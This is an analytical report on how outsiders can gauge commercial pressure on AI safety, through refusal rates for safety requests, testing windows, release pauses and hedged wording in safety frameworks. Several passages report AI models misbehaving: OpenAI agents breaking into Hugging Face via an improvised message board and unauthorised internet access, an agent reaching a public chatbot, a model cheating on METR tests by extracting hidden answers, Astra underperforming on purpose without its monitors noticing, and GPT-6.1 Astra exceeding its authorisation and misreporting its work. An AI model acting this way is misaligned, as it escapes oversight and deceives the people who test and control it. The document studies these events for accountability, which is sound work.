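| Safety needs | 100 | 100 |
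| Requests filed | 100 | 40 |
| Requests refused | 30 | 4 |
| Refusal rate | 30% | 10% |
| Needs nobody raised | 0 | 60 |
| Needs unmet in total | 30 | 64 |

Lab B has a third of Lab A's refusal rate and more than twice as many unmet needs. In general,

unmet share of needs = 1 − f × (1 − r)

where f is the share of needs that staff turn into requests and r is the refusal rate. If Lab B granted every request it received, 60 of its needs would still go unmet. With its refusal rate at 10%, its staff would have to file about 78 requests before it did as well as Lab A.

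The refusal rate can also rise when conditions improve. Suppose Lab B appoints a manager whom the staff trust, so they file all 100 requests, and the manager refuses 20. The refusal rate doubles from 10% to 20%, while unmet needs fall from 64 to 20.

Outsiders can't observe f, and the company may not know it either, because no one records the needs that staff don't raise. Anonymous staff surveys can help. An auditor could also take the serious flaws that came to light after launch, find out which ones staff had noticed beforehand, and count how many of those had led to a request. This method would overstate how often staff stay silent, because a flaw that someone reported and managers agreed to fix would rarely come to light after launch. It could still be used to test a company's claim that its staff always speak up.

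A low refusal rate can therefore occur in very different workplaces. Managers may trust the safety team and usually agree with it. Staff may have given up asking. Or the team may file mostly trivial requests that it knows managers will approve, and not raise the expensive ones. Commercial pressure makes managers more likely to refuse and staff less likely to ask, so it can raise or lower the refusal rate. Without an estimate of f, the likelihood ratio for a low rate could be above or below 1.

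A refusal can also be correct, and a safety team whose requests are never refused may be asking for too little. It can be reasonable to refuse a tester who wants a month to repeat work that another team has already done, or who asks for a safeguard that would block thousands of harmless questions to stop one harmful one. Safety projects compete with one another for chips too, so a log would also include defensible trade-offs such as Anthropic's delay to its Moonshot projects.

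Comparing refusal rates across teams can help separate commercial pressure from ordinary scarcity. If managers refuse 30% of the safety team's requests for chips and 35% of similar requests from capability researchers, chips are probably just scarce. If they refuse only 5% of the capability researchers' requests, scarcity explains much less of why the safety team is refused. A safety refusal rate that climbs in the weeks before each launch would also suggest that the launch schedule contributes to the refusals.

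### OpenAI's Superalignment team

No leading developer appears to publish how often it refuses or overrides safety requests, or how long open requests have been waiting. Anthropic's September 2026 measurements do not cover what its safety staff asked for. Outsiders have to reconstruct individual cases from former employees, leaked messages and companies' accounts of their own accidents. These sources heavily overrepresent refusals that ended badly, because people rarely leak requests that managers granted.

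The best-known refusals were at OpenAI in 2023 and 2024. In July 2023 the company announced the Superalignment team, led by Ilya Sutskever, then its chief scientist, and the researcher Jan Leike. It promised the team 20% of the computing power it had secured by that date, over four years. Both men left in May 2024, and Leike joined Anthropic that month. OpenAI dissolved the team within days of their departure and moved its members to other research groups. Leike wrote on X that his team had sometimes been "struggling for compute" and that safety had come second to "shiny products". Sam Altman replied publicly that Leike was right and the company had more to do. Fortune then reported, citing about half a dozen people familiar with the team, that managers had repeatedly turned down its requests for more chips and that its allocation had never come close to 20%.

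The promise makes these refusals more informative than most. Managers often refuse requests that exceed a team's budget, but refusing a request that would still leave the team below its promised allocation at least postpones a public commitment. However, Fortune's sources also said that OpenAI had never settled how to calculate the 20%. If the company meant a total to be used over four years, it could have given the team little in the first ten months and planned to make up the difference later. The team was disbanded before anyone could find out whether this was the case.

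Outsiders still don't know how many requests the team filed, how large they were, what reasons managers gave or how other teams' requests were treated. The comparison with other teams matters because chips were scarce throughout the industry at the time. Leike blamed the priority given to products. He was in a position to know, but he was also a party to the dispute. The case makes commercial pressure on the team fairly likely, but it gives no basis for estimating a refusal rate, either for the team or for OpenAI as a whole.

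### The warnings before the Hugging Face incident

Two years later, OpenAI's AI agents broke into Hugging Face during an internal test of their hacking skills. This time the company published an account of its own mistakes, *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026). According to that account, an internal team noticed in late May that an agent was using an improvised message board and that agents were reaching the internet when they should not have been able to, but nobody raised the alarm in a way that led to an adequate response.

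OpenAI had a second chance to intervene on 27 June, when a monitoring tool alerted staff to suspicious activity. Responders traced it to agents that were using the message board, and the on-call staff decided that the evaluation did not need to stop, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026). OpenAI opened a security incident on 5 July, after the agents' activity had knocked out an internal service. The security team closed some of the gaps and rebuilt the service, and the evaluations resumed. OpenAI acknowledges that the leaders handling this incident were unaware of the message board and did not grasp the significance of the agents' communication. Two groups of staff had already come across the board, one in May and one in June. The break-in at Hugging Face began on 11 July, and OpenAI did not begin stopping the evaluation runs until 19 July.

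OpenAI's two accounts, both dated 26 August, differ slightly in how much blame the company accepts. In the technical report, OpenAI conceded that early signals "could have" led to a faster response, a passage Metz and Stone quote in *OpenAI says it could have reacted sooner to prevent AI hack of Hugging Face*. In the accompanying post, it wrote "should have", which is an admission that someone had a duty to act.

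A request log might have contained almost nothing about these events. The published accounts mention no formal request in late May to halt the tests or close the gap, and if nobody made one, managers had nothing to refuse. The June decision comes closer to an override, since staff looked at a warning and let the run continue, but the accounts don't describe anyone objecting. OpenAI's refusal and override rates could both have been zero for the whole period. If someone had filed a request in late May and received no answer, it would have been more than six weeks old when the break-in began. A list of open requests should alert a senior manager to that kind of delay.

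Emails from the preceding months are much closer to showing a refused request. DT Next's *OpenAI Ignored Employees Who Warned It Wasn’t Doing Enough About Security*, which carries a New York Times report from September 2026, says two employees emailed top executives that the company was not properly monitoring its newest models during testing. Executives replied that the tests had to go ahead as quickly as possible so that the models could come out on time. The employees said no extra security measures followed. An OpenAI spokesman responded that the company takes such concerns seriously and has internal channels for raising them.

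If the report is accurate, it documents both a refusal and a commercial reason for it, two facts that most cases lack. The emails also described a weakness that later mattered. OpenAI found that the system it uses to monitor models' written reasoning did not run on the evaluations in question. The current version of that system would have alerted the security team more than a day before the models breached Hugging Face.

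But the evidence does not connect the executives' reply directly to the break-in. DT Next does not identify the tests that the employees had in mind. OpenAI never meant to release the research model that did most of the damage, so a launch date does not obviously explain why its tests went unmonitored. Neither Axios nor OpenAI gives a commercial reason for the failures of May and June, which may have come from poor communication between teams or from the difficulty of telling a serious alert from a trivial one. Hugging Face had a similar problem with alerts. *Deviant Machines* (Lemieux and Abouzeid, 2026), a criminological study of that summer's AI incidents, notes that Hugging Face's security system detected the attack but rated the alert too low to page the on-call team.

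The employees also told the Times that Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, and Dane Stuckey, its chief information security officer, made many of the day-to-day security decisions. A log that named the decision-maker would let an auditor check whether requests fared worse when they went to an executive with wider commercial duties than when they went to a security specialist. Warnings also came from independent researchers, who said that OpenAI at first disregarded the security bugs they reported. The spokesman said the company had acted on them immediately. A log that covered only employees' requests would leave out that dispute.

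OpenAI has also stopped work when its own staff found a problem. In a separate case, it paused internal access to a model built to work alone for long periods, after monitored use revealed behaviour that the company's evaluations had missed. It restored access after adding safeguards. A log of safety requests would record this pause as a decision in the safety team's favour, and a fair refusal rate would include every such case in its denominator.

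After the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI paused some of its training and began to rewrite its rules on when staff must escalate a concern, which teams must respond, and who can stop a run or approve its restart. For the most severe alerts, responders should now pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false. This makes pausing the default, whereas on 27 June the evaluation continued because staff saw no need to stop it. The rule also makes it possible to measure the share of severe alerts after which the activity continued without anyone having cleared it.

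### Normalisation of deviance

Staff at OpenAI saw the agents misbehave in May and again in June, and the tests continued. In her study of the space shuttle *Challenger*, the sociologist Diane Vaughan coined the term "normalisation of deviance" for a process in which people repeatedly break a safety norm without disaster and come to regard the breach as normal. *The Normalization of Deviance in AI Development* (Barkett, Graham and colleagues, 2026) applies the idea to AI companies and stresses that this can happen without anyone acting in bad faith. The managers who approved the *Challenger* launch sincerely believed that it was safe.

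The reasons recorded in a request log may all be honest. A manager who knowingly trades safety for revenue might leave a trace in the log, but one who has watched ten risky launches go well will sincerely write that experience shows the risk is acceptable. Barkett and colleagues call this false assurance from prior success. It also makes the last field in the log harder to interpret, since a safe launch after a refused request does not prove that the refusal was right.

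Other industries have detailed records, but investigators usually assembled them after people had died. On the night before the *Challenger* launch in January 1986, engineers at the contractor Morton Thiokol argued against flying in freezing weather because the rubber O-rings that sealed the booster rockets might fail. Managers overruled them, and the shuttle broke apart 73 seconds into its flight, killing all seven astronauts. Engineers had documented O-ring damage for years. Barkett and colleagues explain that as the schedule slipped, the burden of proof had moved from those who wanted to fly to those who wanted to wait.

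The presidential commission that investigated the accident also found repeated waivers, which are formal permissions to proceed although a safety requirement has not been met. NASA had imposed a launch constraint over the O-rings in 1985, and a manager then waived it for each flight that followed. No rule required senior management to consider these waivers. The commission also found that Thiokol's managers had reversed their engineers' advice and recommended the launch, and that the officials who made the final decision never learned of the original objection. Because the objection never reached them, a log kept at the top of NASA would have recorded the contractor as in favour of launching.

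Repeated waivers are a better warning sign than a single refusal, and they are easy to count. The sixth decision to accept the same hazard deserves more scrutiny than the first, but it usually gets less. Severity ratings can also fall simply because staff get used to a fault, so that one rated critical in January is rated minor by June. A log should therefore link all entries about the same hazard and keep the earlier ratings.

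The other two accidents show how a problem can be missing from a log altogether. Operators at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant, which partially melted down in March 1979, had for years used improvised workarounds for small faults. They did not systematically report or analyse these, because treating every fault as a possible crisis would have been unmanageable. Without formal requests, there were no refusals to log, much as with OpenAI's late-May sighting.

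Two Boeing 737 MAX aircraft crashed in 2018 and 2019. Boeing had faced competition from a new Airbus model and modified an old design because that was faster and cheaper than designing a new aircraft. Its employees carried out much of the safety certification on behalf of the regulator, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA). A congressional investigation later found that FAA managers had overruled their own engineers' concerns about certification, so Boeing's records alone would have given an incomplete count of the objections to its aircraft.

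Barkett and colleagues chose these accidents because investigators had documented them thoroughly. They acknowledge that the cases show how the process works, not how often it ends in disaster. They also cite a review of 33 studies that found the same process in oil and gas, nuclear power, aviation, healthcare and rail. This evidence does not show how many organisations waived similar warnings and never had an accident, so it is unknown how well a waiver predicts one.

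It is too early to say whether normalisation of deviance explains what happened at OpenAI. Barkett and colleagues think the conditions for it are present across AI development but concede that the evidence also fits organisations learning under difficult conditions. Lemieux and Abouzeid treat it as a hypothesis, because one episode at each company is not evidence of repeated acceptance and no public record of decisions is long enough to test it. They do think the seven weeks between the agents' first message and the July outage look like an incubation period, in which warnings build up unrecognised.

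A request log kept for several years could help to determine whether a company is learning or normalising risk. Barkett and colleagues suggest checking whether a company changes its written policies in response to new safety information, which would point to learning, or in response to its competitors, which would point to normalising risk. The same test would work on decisions. Managers who begin to waive a hazard after new experiments show that it is smaller than they thought may well have learned something, but if the waivers begin when a rival announces a launch, commercial pressure is the more likely explanation.

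Barkett and colleagues also want companies to document safety objections formally, answer them in writing, and escalate them through people outside the management chain that is under pressure to ship. That would produce most of the log described above. It would also encourage staff to file objections, since they could expect at least an answer from someone who is not responsible for the launch date.

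### How to lower the rates without granting more

Informal refusal is the easiest way to lower a refusal rate, and the hardest to detect. For example, a manager tells a tester over lunch that there is no point in asking for another month of testing, and the tester doesn't ask. Suppose that staff at Lab A would have filed 100 requests and managers would have refused 30, but managers talk staff out of filing 25 of those 30. Staff now file 75 requests and managers refuse 5, so the refusal rate falls from 30% to 7% even though the lab still has 30 unmet needs.

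Objections can also disappear if managers persuade the objector to withdraw or record the objection as a "comment". Thiokol's reversal kept an objection from reaching NASA's decision-makers. Companies can limit this by letting staff file a verbally refused request without their manager's permission, and by keeping withdrawn objections in the count with the date and reason for withdrawal. The log would also have to include emails like those at OpenAI, or it would miss requests made to executives by email.

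A lab can lower its refusal rate by splitting the requests it grants into smaller ones. If it grants seven requests and refuses three, its refusal rate is 30%. If it divides each granted request into five, it has 35 granted and 3 refused, and the rate drops to about 8%. Staff who want to embarrass their managers could raise the rate by splitting the requests they expect to be refused. Grouping requests by the need behind them removes both effects.

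A company can also split a risky decision into steps, none of which seems worth objecting to. Boeing did something like this, though not necessarily on purpose, with the flight-control software involved in both crashes. The software began as a minor system for rare situations. Boeing then expanded its authority in stages and made it depend on a single sensor, and each change was assessed as acceptable. To catch this, a reviewer would have to compare the final design with the original, because each change would look reasonable on its own.

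The refusal rate leaves out requests that managers postpone indefinitely, because it counts only decided requests. Suppose a safety team files ten requests two months before a launch. Managers grant six within five days and never answer the other four. The refusal rate is zero and the average decision takes at most five days. Both figures look excellent, but the company launches the model with four requests still open.

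If those requests concerned work that had to happen before launch, launching amounted to refusing them, and counting them as refused gives a rate of 40%. A developer could adopt that rule in advance by giving every request a date after which an answer no longer matters, and counting the request as refused if it has no answer by then. Managers might still close an old request on the grounds that a newer model has replaced the one it concerned. If the newer model has the same weakness, the request should carry over with its original filing date.

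## Time allowed for testing, and releases held back

Outsiders will rarely see a developer's log of safety requests, but they can sometimes work out how long testing lasted, because releases and some tests have public dates.

### Four measures and what can be reconstructed

testing window = release date − date of the final version

outside access = days for which testers outside the company could use the model before release

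version match = whether the version they tested was the version released

report lag = date of the system card − release date

Developers often give testers a checkpoint, an intermediate version of a model saved during training. OpenAI has given outside laboratories early checkpoints since GPT-4. Testing a checkpoint leaves developers time to fix the problems testers find, but later training can add a skill or weaken a safeguard, so some testing has to wait for the final version. The report lag shows whether people could read the results before they started using the model, but it doesn't measure the testing itself.

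Report lag is the easiest of the four to reconstruct because both dates are usually public. Developers rarely say what day they stopped changing a model, so the testing window is the hardest to reconstruct.

The best public record of outside testers' access comes from METR, a non-profit that tests what AI models can do without human help. METR received an earlier checkpoint of OpenAI's GPT-4.5 one week before the model's release in February 2025. For GPT-5, released that August, it had four weeks. In 2026 METR tested the final checkpoint of GPT-5.6 Sol, so the tested version was a good match for the released one, but METR (2026) does not state how many days the testers had. OpenAI's legal and communications teams had to approve the report before publication. METR says this review changed none of its conclusions, but that OpenAI had the legal right to block any that relied on confidential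 information.

The dates for GPT-6 Astra come from OpenAI. On 7 August 2026, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that, after evaluations over the previous few days, it could not rule out that the model had "critical" hacking skills, the top level in its safety framework. It released the model 27 days later, on 3 September, and published its *Safety overview* (2026) and the full system card the same day, so the report lag was zero. The testing window was probably shorter than 27 days, because OpenAI strengthened Astra's safeguards during those weeks, partly by training it to refuse more harmful requests, and the model it tested in early August may have differed from the one it released.

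### The 2025 reports of shortened testing

In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had cut safety testing from months to days. GPT-4 had received six months of testing, while testers of the new o3 model had days, according to The Decoder's *Security testing under pressure as OpenAI accelerates AI development*. The newspaper spoke to eight people, all staff or outside testers, according to JikGuard's *OpenAI used to test its AI models for months* (2025). Sources attributed the shorter tests to OpenAI's desire to keep pace with Meta, Google and xAI. One current tester, quoted in City AM's *OpenAI cuts safety tests in ‘reckless’ AI push*, called the change "reckless".

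They also complained about the kind of testing. OpenAI had committed to fine-tuning its models (training them further on specialist material) to find out how much they could help someone make a biological weapon. The Financial Times reported that OpenAI had done this only with older, less capable models. A former technical employee also criticised the practice of testing checkpoints instead of final versions.

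OpenAI answered that its checkpoints were nearly identical to the final models and that automation had made testing more efficient. Johannes Heidecke, who leads its safety systems, said the company had a good balance between speed and thoroughness. No agreed standard existed for fine-tuning tests, and OpenAI said it followed best practice and documented its methods.

METR supported part of the testers' complaint on the record. According to TechCrunch's *OpenAI partner says it had relatively little time to test*, METR wrote that it had evaluated o3 "in a relatively short time" and with simple tools, and that more effort would probably have produced higher scores. METR depends on OpenAI for early access, so it had little to gain by exaggerating.

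Testing time fell less steadily than the contrast between six months and a few days suggests. According to OpenAI, outside red teams had access to various snapshots of the o1 models from early August to mid-September 2024, about six weeks. METR had four weeks with GPT-5, after the complaints. One group's access is weak evidence of how long others had, and the figures fit a schedule that varied from launch to launch at least as well as a steady fall.

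Longer tests can find problems that shorter ones miss. According to Windows Central, a person familiar with GPT-4's testing said that some dangerous capabilities emerged only two months into it. The same article cites a 2024 report that OpenAI sent out invitations to GPT-4o's launch party before its safety team ran the tests. The invitations are good evidence that the company had set the launch date before it knew the results.

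### Reports that came late or never

In the spring of 2025, two companies released models without system cards. Google made Gemini 2.5 Pro available in March and published its model card, Google's name for a system card, about three weeks later. It explained that the first release was experimental. OpenAI released GPT-4.1 in April and said it did not need a system card because it was not a frontier model. Each explanation depended on the company's own definition, Google's of a release and OpenAI's of a frontier model.

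A similar dispute arose in February 2026, when Google updated Deep Think, a mode of Gemini 3 for hard problems. The update scored 84.6% on a test of abstract reasoning, compared with 31.1% for Gemini 3 Pro. Under its framework, Google promises new evaluations after a material increase in performance. According to Gallagher, in *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments*, a spokesperson first said that the evaluations of Gemini 3 Pro applied because Deep Think ran on that model. Google later said that it had also done further safety evaluations, which confirmed that the model was safe to launch. A week after the update, Google released Gemini 3.1 Pro with its own model card, and Gallagher infers that the updated Deep Think had already been running on the new model. If so, the report lag was seven days. Google may well have finished its tests before launch, in which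 case only the publication was late.

Late reports now carry more legal risk. Gallagher notes that California and New York have passed laws requiring frontier developers to publish safety frameworks and follow them, so a company that promises a report in its framework may have to produce one. A short lag will then partly reflect legal compliance, which makes it weaker evidence about commercial pressure than it was in 2025.

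### Why days and percentages can disagree

Developers now release models more often, which makes testing times harder to compare. The figures below describe a hypothetical company that switches from releasing a model every six months to releasing one every six weeks.

| | Old schedule | New schedule |
|---|---|---|
| Days between releases | 182 | 42 |
| Days of testing per release | 30 | 10 |
| Testing as a share of the cycle | 16% | 24% |
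| Releases per year | 2 | 8.7 |
| Days of testing per year | 60 | 87 |

Each model gets a third of the testing time it used to get, but the share of time spent on testing rises by half, and the yearly total also rises. The company could truthfully announce that it spends more of its time on testing than before.

Whether the models are less well tested depends on how much changes from one to the next. Ten days may be enough for a small update, since most of what testers learned about the previous version still holds, but is much less likely to be enough for a jump like Deep Think's. A problem that takes two months to surface won't appear in ten days on either schedule, and eight short tests can't replace one long test if each starts again with a new model. An outsider who has to choose one figure should use the days per release and report the size of the change with it.

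Automation makes the number of days a less reliable measure of how much testing was done. OpenAI's safety overview for Astra describes a simulation built from more than 54,000 coding tasks that its staff had given its models. A person reviewing ten tasks an hour, forty hours a week, would need more than two and a half years to review them all. Ten days of testing in 2026 can therefore cover far more than ten days in 2023, so Heidecke's defence is stronger now than when he made it.

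Some testing cannot go much faster. METR tried to measure the length of task that GPT-5.6 Sol could complete half the time, expressed as the hours a skilled person would need. The model often cheated, for example by extracting hidden answers. The estimate was about 11 hours if METR counted cheating as failure, 71 hours if it discarded those attempts, and more than 270 hours if it counted them as successes. METR considered none of the three estimates robust. More computing power would have produced more attempts, but it would not have settled how to count the ones that involved cheating.

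Automated tests can also miss deliberate underperformance. OpenAI found that Astra, when instructed to do badly on purpose, could do so without its monitors detecting it. If a future model did that unprompted, thousands of extra test runs might all give the same falsely reassuring result. Figures for testing time would be more informative if developers reported days of expert work separately from automated runs and listed the planned tests that staff had not finished by launch day.

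### Pauses and withheld releases in 2026

Costly delays are evidence in the other direction, and since the summer of 2026 there have been several to judge.

In July, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face after staff had seen warnings and not acted on them. OpenAI then paused reinforcement learning (training in which a model earns rewards for succeeding at tasks) for two weeks on its latest models intended for release, and kept its largest planned run on hold for longer. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) estimates that the new monitoring uses roughly 20% as much computing power as running the models it watches, and describes "great cost and delays to frontier research". OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) reports that the large run restarted on 28 August, though some smaller ones stayed on hold.

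The pause was partial. Fortune (2026) reported that smaller training runs and work on customer products continued. OpenAI would not say when the slowdown had begun, according to The Insider's *OpenAI объявила о замедлении разработки ИИ после сбоя в контроле над агентами*, so outsiders cannot check its length. Part of the delay to Astra followed from an existing rule, as Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) explained. OpenAI's framework required stronger safeguards once the company could not rule out critical hacking skills. OpenAI still deserves some credit for following a rule that had become expensive, because it wrote the framework and made the judgement that triggered it.

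OpenAI stopped again in September, after an agent in a training run that should have been offline reached a public chatbot on the 20th. A monitor flagged this after 15 minutes, and the run stopped about two and a half hours later, according to Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns*. It is unclear whether the alert was severe enough for OpenAI's 30-minute rule to apply, but the time from alert to shutdown is a useful measure either way, and a developer's monitoring records should contain it.

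The company then halted training and most other use of tools by its most capable models. It resumed on 1 October, after 11 days, according to Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Resumes Advanced AI Training Following Security Strengthenings*. During the pause, OpenAI had teams of AI agents attack its defences, and it closed the routes they found to the internet. Three weeks later, METR and another evaluator, Redwood Research, described weaknesses they had found in an earlier review of OpenAI's internal systems. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reported that OpenAI told the evaluators it had fixed all the weaknesses affecting its production safeguards, but that they had not verified this.

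Between the two dates OpenAI also dropped the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra. CBS News' *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns* quotes Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, as saying that the model "didn't quite meet the bar" for staying within its authorisation and for telling users what it had done. Jain described a trade-off between keeping a model within bounds and getting it to persist with hard tasks. GPT-6.1 Astra was more persistent than earlier models, which customers would have liked.

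Anthropic disclosed its own delays on 26 October, when it made its S-1 public. NDTV's *Anthropic Halts AI Training Over Security Concerns Ahead Of IPO* reports that the company had put off the first stage of training for a new frontier model by more than a month to better protect the model and its intellectual property from theft. After its own agents got into outside companies' systems, Anthropic also paused its higher-risk reinforcement learning environments and suspended some cybersecurity tests. The suspended tests should not count as a delay for safety, because a company that stops a dangerous test and still releases the model on schedule has tested it less. The Indian Express (2026) reported these delays alongside Anthropic's admission that it needs ever more capable models to win customers and increase revenue.

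### Other reasons to wait

Fear of lawsuits, itself a commercial motive, probably explains some of this, and political pressure was also growing. Senator Bernie Sanders sent a letter demanding a halt to AI development a week before OpenAI announced its pause on 18 August. The letter cannot have caused the pause, which was already two weeks old when OpenAI announced it. The Federal Trade Commission, which enforces American consumer law, sent Anthropic a formal demand for information in October, but Anthropic could have anticipated it much earlier.

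Reputation is a weaker explanation for Anthropic's month-long delay than for OpenAI's pauses. OpenAI announced its August pause in a blog post and a statement by Sam Altman. Anthropic disclosed its delay among the risk factors in its S-1, where companies list what might hurt investors and can be sued for omissions. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, the blogger thezvi thinks the filing plays down the company's willingness to bear real costs for safety. If so, the company is unlikely to be using the delay to promote itself. The delay's stated purpose, protection against theft, is a bigger problem for counting it as evidence, because such protection serves both safety and commercial interests.

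Some people suspected that OpenAI's August pause covered up a training run that was going badly. 刘 (2026) reported this suspicion in *“急踩刹车”，OpenAI暂缓前沿模型训练两周*, an article for the Chinese business outlet Yicai, and pointed out that outsiders can hardly tell a genuine pause from a cover-up. The article also gave reasons to think that waiting was costly. OpenAI's revenue had grown by 18% from the first quarter to the second, its operating loss had widened from $9.3 billion to $12.3 billion, and some investors were disappointed that it was falling behind Anthropic. But Altman said that he still expected to release a new model soon and that the pause would affect later ones, so much of the cost would come later.

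OpenAI restarted the large run ten days after the announcement, which counts somewhat against the suspicion, since it would be odd to restart a failed run. GPT-6.1 Astra is harder to settle because an agent that exceeds its instructions and misreports its work is both dangerous and a bad product, and customers would soon have complained. According to Israel National News' *OpenAI scraps new AI model release over safety standards*, OpenAI had just added GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna to its range and had more models coming. Dropping one model may therefore have done it little commercial harm. If a company withheld a popular model because of a danger its customers would never notice, that would be much stronger evidence.

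In Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to news that Open AI has halted roll out*, Fazl Barez of the University of Oxford welcomed OpenAI's decision but wanted a way to find out how the company had reached it. A dated test result, the threshold set before the test and the names of those who decided would help an auditor check whether the safety team had objected first or the product team had already lost interest.

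### A pause after an accident

Most of these delays followed a public failure. Almost any company would pause after one, so the delay is only weak evidence that a firm is free of commercial pressure. In an invented example, 80% of firms under pressure and 90% of other firms might pause training after their agents attacked an outside company. The likelihood ratio is 80/90, or 0.89, which would lower an observer's estimate that the firm was under pressure only from 50% to 47%. Without a public failure, perhaps 5% of pressured firms and 20% of others would hold back a finished model. That ratio is 0.25, which would lower the same estimate from 50% to 20%.

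OpenAI's July and September incidents fit the first case. GPT-6.1 Astra falls between the two, because OpenAI acted on its own tests before the model had harmed anyone, but while politicians, reporters and investigators were watching the company closely.

These pauses also reveal little about the months before the accident. A company that tested too little because of a launch date in May may pause for weeks in August, and the pause might be longer because there is more to repair. Days spent on a pause should therefore be excluded from any average of testing time, or the company with the worst accident would appear to have tested the longest. A more useful indicator would be whether testing time stays longer once attention has moved on. OpenAI said in *Managing frontier AI risk* (18 November 2026) that its new requirements were slowing its releases. The dates of its next few launches can be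 used to check this.

### Previews and use inside the company

A developer can lengthen its reported testing time by changing what it calls a release. Suppose a company finishes a model on 1 March, opens a "preview" to paying customers on 11 March and announces general availability on 10 April. It can report 40 days of testing before general availability, although customers had access to the model after 10 days.

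OpenAI called its work before the general availability of GPT-5.6 its "most extensive evaluation period yet" and said the work continued during a preview. This may have been sensible, because a preview for a small group of vetted users turns up problems that laboratory tests miss and limits the harm a flaw can do. An "experimental" model that anyone can use, like Gemini 2.5 Pro in March 2025, offers much less of that protection. Developers should therefore give the date of each release stage and say how many people had access.

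Public release dates don't capture internal use. OpenAI has since deactivated the unreleased model in the Hugging Face break-in, according to Fortune (2026). That model never had a release date, so it has no testing window in the sense defined above. Developers also have a commercial reason to use new models internally as early as possible, because a model that writes code or runs experiments helps the company compete months before any customer pays for it.

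OpenAI required Astra to pass an alignment evaluation before staff could use it, and now requires a safety review before a model moves from research to internal use and another before it goes to customers. On 16 November, the company signed agreements with four outside assessors, whose first assessments will focus on models during training and internal use. One of them, Apollo Research, will have six people working inside OpenAI for four months. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, thezvi welcomed the choice of assessors but argued that their access falls short of the employee-level access Altman promised in September.

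If models are reviewed at each stage, the testing window could run from the final version to the day anyone outside the testing team first uses the model for ordinary work. If staff also have to wait for the tests, a company can no longer lengthen its reported testing window by giving the model to its own engineers first and to its customers later.

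## The wording of safety reports, safety policies and investor filings

The wording of a safety report can show commercial pressure even when the report comes out on time. A company that expects to break a promise can change "will" to "may" in its next safety framework, and a company that had little time for testing can write a vaguer system card. These documents are public, so outsiders can look for such changes without the company's help.

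### Counting hedges and binding verbs

A reader can count hedges by sorting a company's sentences about its own future conduct by verb. "We will pause" and "we commit to publish" are binding, while "we may pause" and "we aim to publish" are hedged.

binding share = binding sentences / (binding sentences + hedged sentences)

The counts of binding and hedged sentences matter as well as the binding share, because the share can fall even if the company withdraws nothing. For example, a framework with 60 binding sentences and 20 hedged ones has a binding share of 75%. If the next version keeps them all and adds 40 hedged sentences about further steps the company may take, the share falls to 50%.

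Software that checks only the verb will misclassify some sentences. "We will consider a pause" commits the company to very little, despite the "will". A program that counts every "may" as a hedge would miss that "staff may not release the model before the review" is a prohibition. It would also penalise the company for admitting a danger in "models may deceive their testers", which isn't about the company's conduct.

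Word lists also have to suit the field. *When Is a Liability Not a Liability?* (Loughran and McDonald, 2011) examined annual reports that American companies filed between 1994 and 2008. Almost three quarters of the words that a general-purpose Harvard dictionary classed as negative, such as "tax" and "liability", were not negative in a financial report. The paper introduced new lists, including one of weak modal verbs such as "may" and "could", and related them to share returns and trading volume. These lists would need rebuilding for AI. A thorough system card is full of words like "attack" and "failure" because it records how testers attacked the model and what failed. A card with few of these words may come from a team that ran out of time for testing.

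### Comparing versions line by line

Comparing two versions of a document shows which promises changed. The reader matches each old sentence with its closest new one and marks it as kept, reworded or deleted, then lists the additions. Someone who doesn't know which version came first should judge whether one wording of each reworded sentence is weaker than the other.

Software can speed this up with a similarity score. One of the simplest is the Jaccard index, the number of different words two texts share divided by the number that appear in either:

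J(A, B) = |A ∩ B| / |A ∪ B|

Changing "will" to "may" in the invented promise "We will pause training if safeguards are inadequate" removes the commitment, but the two versions share seven of their nine distinct words, giving a similarity score of 0.78. "We will stop training when protections are insufficient" means nearly the same as the original but scores only 0.33. Similarity scores are useful for finding passages that someone should read, but they are a poor measure of how much a change matters.

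Changes in the wording of investor filings can predict a company's later performance. *Lazy Prices* (2020), by Cohen, Malloy and Nguyen, compared American companies' annual and quarterly reports from 1995 to 2014 with the same companies' earlier reports, using the Jaccard index and three other similarity measures. A simulated strategy of buying shares in companies that had barely changed their text and betting against those that had changed it most earned up to 1.88% a month more than standard measures of risk would explain. Changes also predicted lower profits and even bankruptcies, and changes to the risk factors were especially informative. Share prices hardly moved on the day of filing, which suggests that investors hadn't noticed the changes.

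Much of that design depends on conditions that AI developers don't meet. Cohen and colleagues studied thousands of companies that filed the same forms on a fixed schedule, and their lawyers normally reused the previous year's text, so a change usually meant something had happened. Only about a dozen AI developers have safety frameworks, and most have published very few versions, at irregular intervals. Safety science is also changing fast, so a framework that stays the same for two years may have been neglected. There is also no equivalent of the share price for testing predictions. Now that Anthropic is a listed company, its annual reports will at least have regular dates, and researchers can compare its risk factors from year to year.

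### Measuring boilerplate

Boilerplate is text so standard that it carries little information about the company using it. To measure it, researchers break each document into overlapping strings of four words, find the strings that appear in many companies' documents, and calculate what share of a document's words are in sentences containing those strings. The same procedure can measure how much text a developer has copied from one system card to the next.

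*The Evolution of 10-K Textual Disclosure* (Dyer, Lang and Stice-Lawrence, 2017) applied such measures to American annual reports from 1996 to 2013. The reports became longer, more repetitive and less specific. Software sorted the text into 150 topics, and three (risk factors, internal controls and the valuation of assets) accounted for virtually all of the extra length. New rules from regulators and accounting bodies explained most of that growth, so the trend came largely from compliance, though it could have been mistaken for evasion.

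Developers can save time and make results easier to compare by copying the description of a standard test from an earlier system card. If a developer copied the conclusions too, despite a large jump in capability, that would be a reason to ask whether anyone had run the tests again.

### Two rewritten frameworks

*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, by the non-profit SaferAI, compared successive versions of xAI's and Google DeepMind's safety frameworks, which both companies revised during the assessment.

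| Developer | Earlier version | Later version |
|---|---|---|
| xAI | Outside red teams would test its safeguards | Outside red teams may receive unredacted publications |
| xAI | Would notify law enforcement "immediately" | "May notify" law enforcement |
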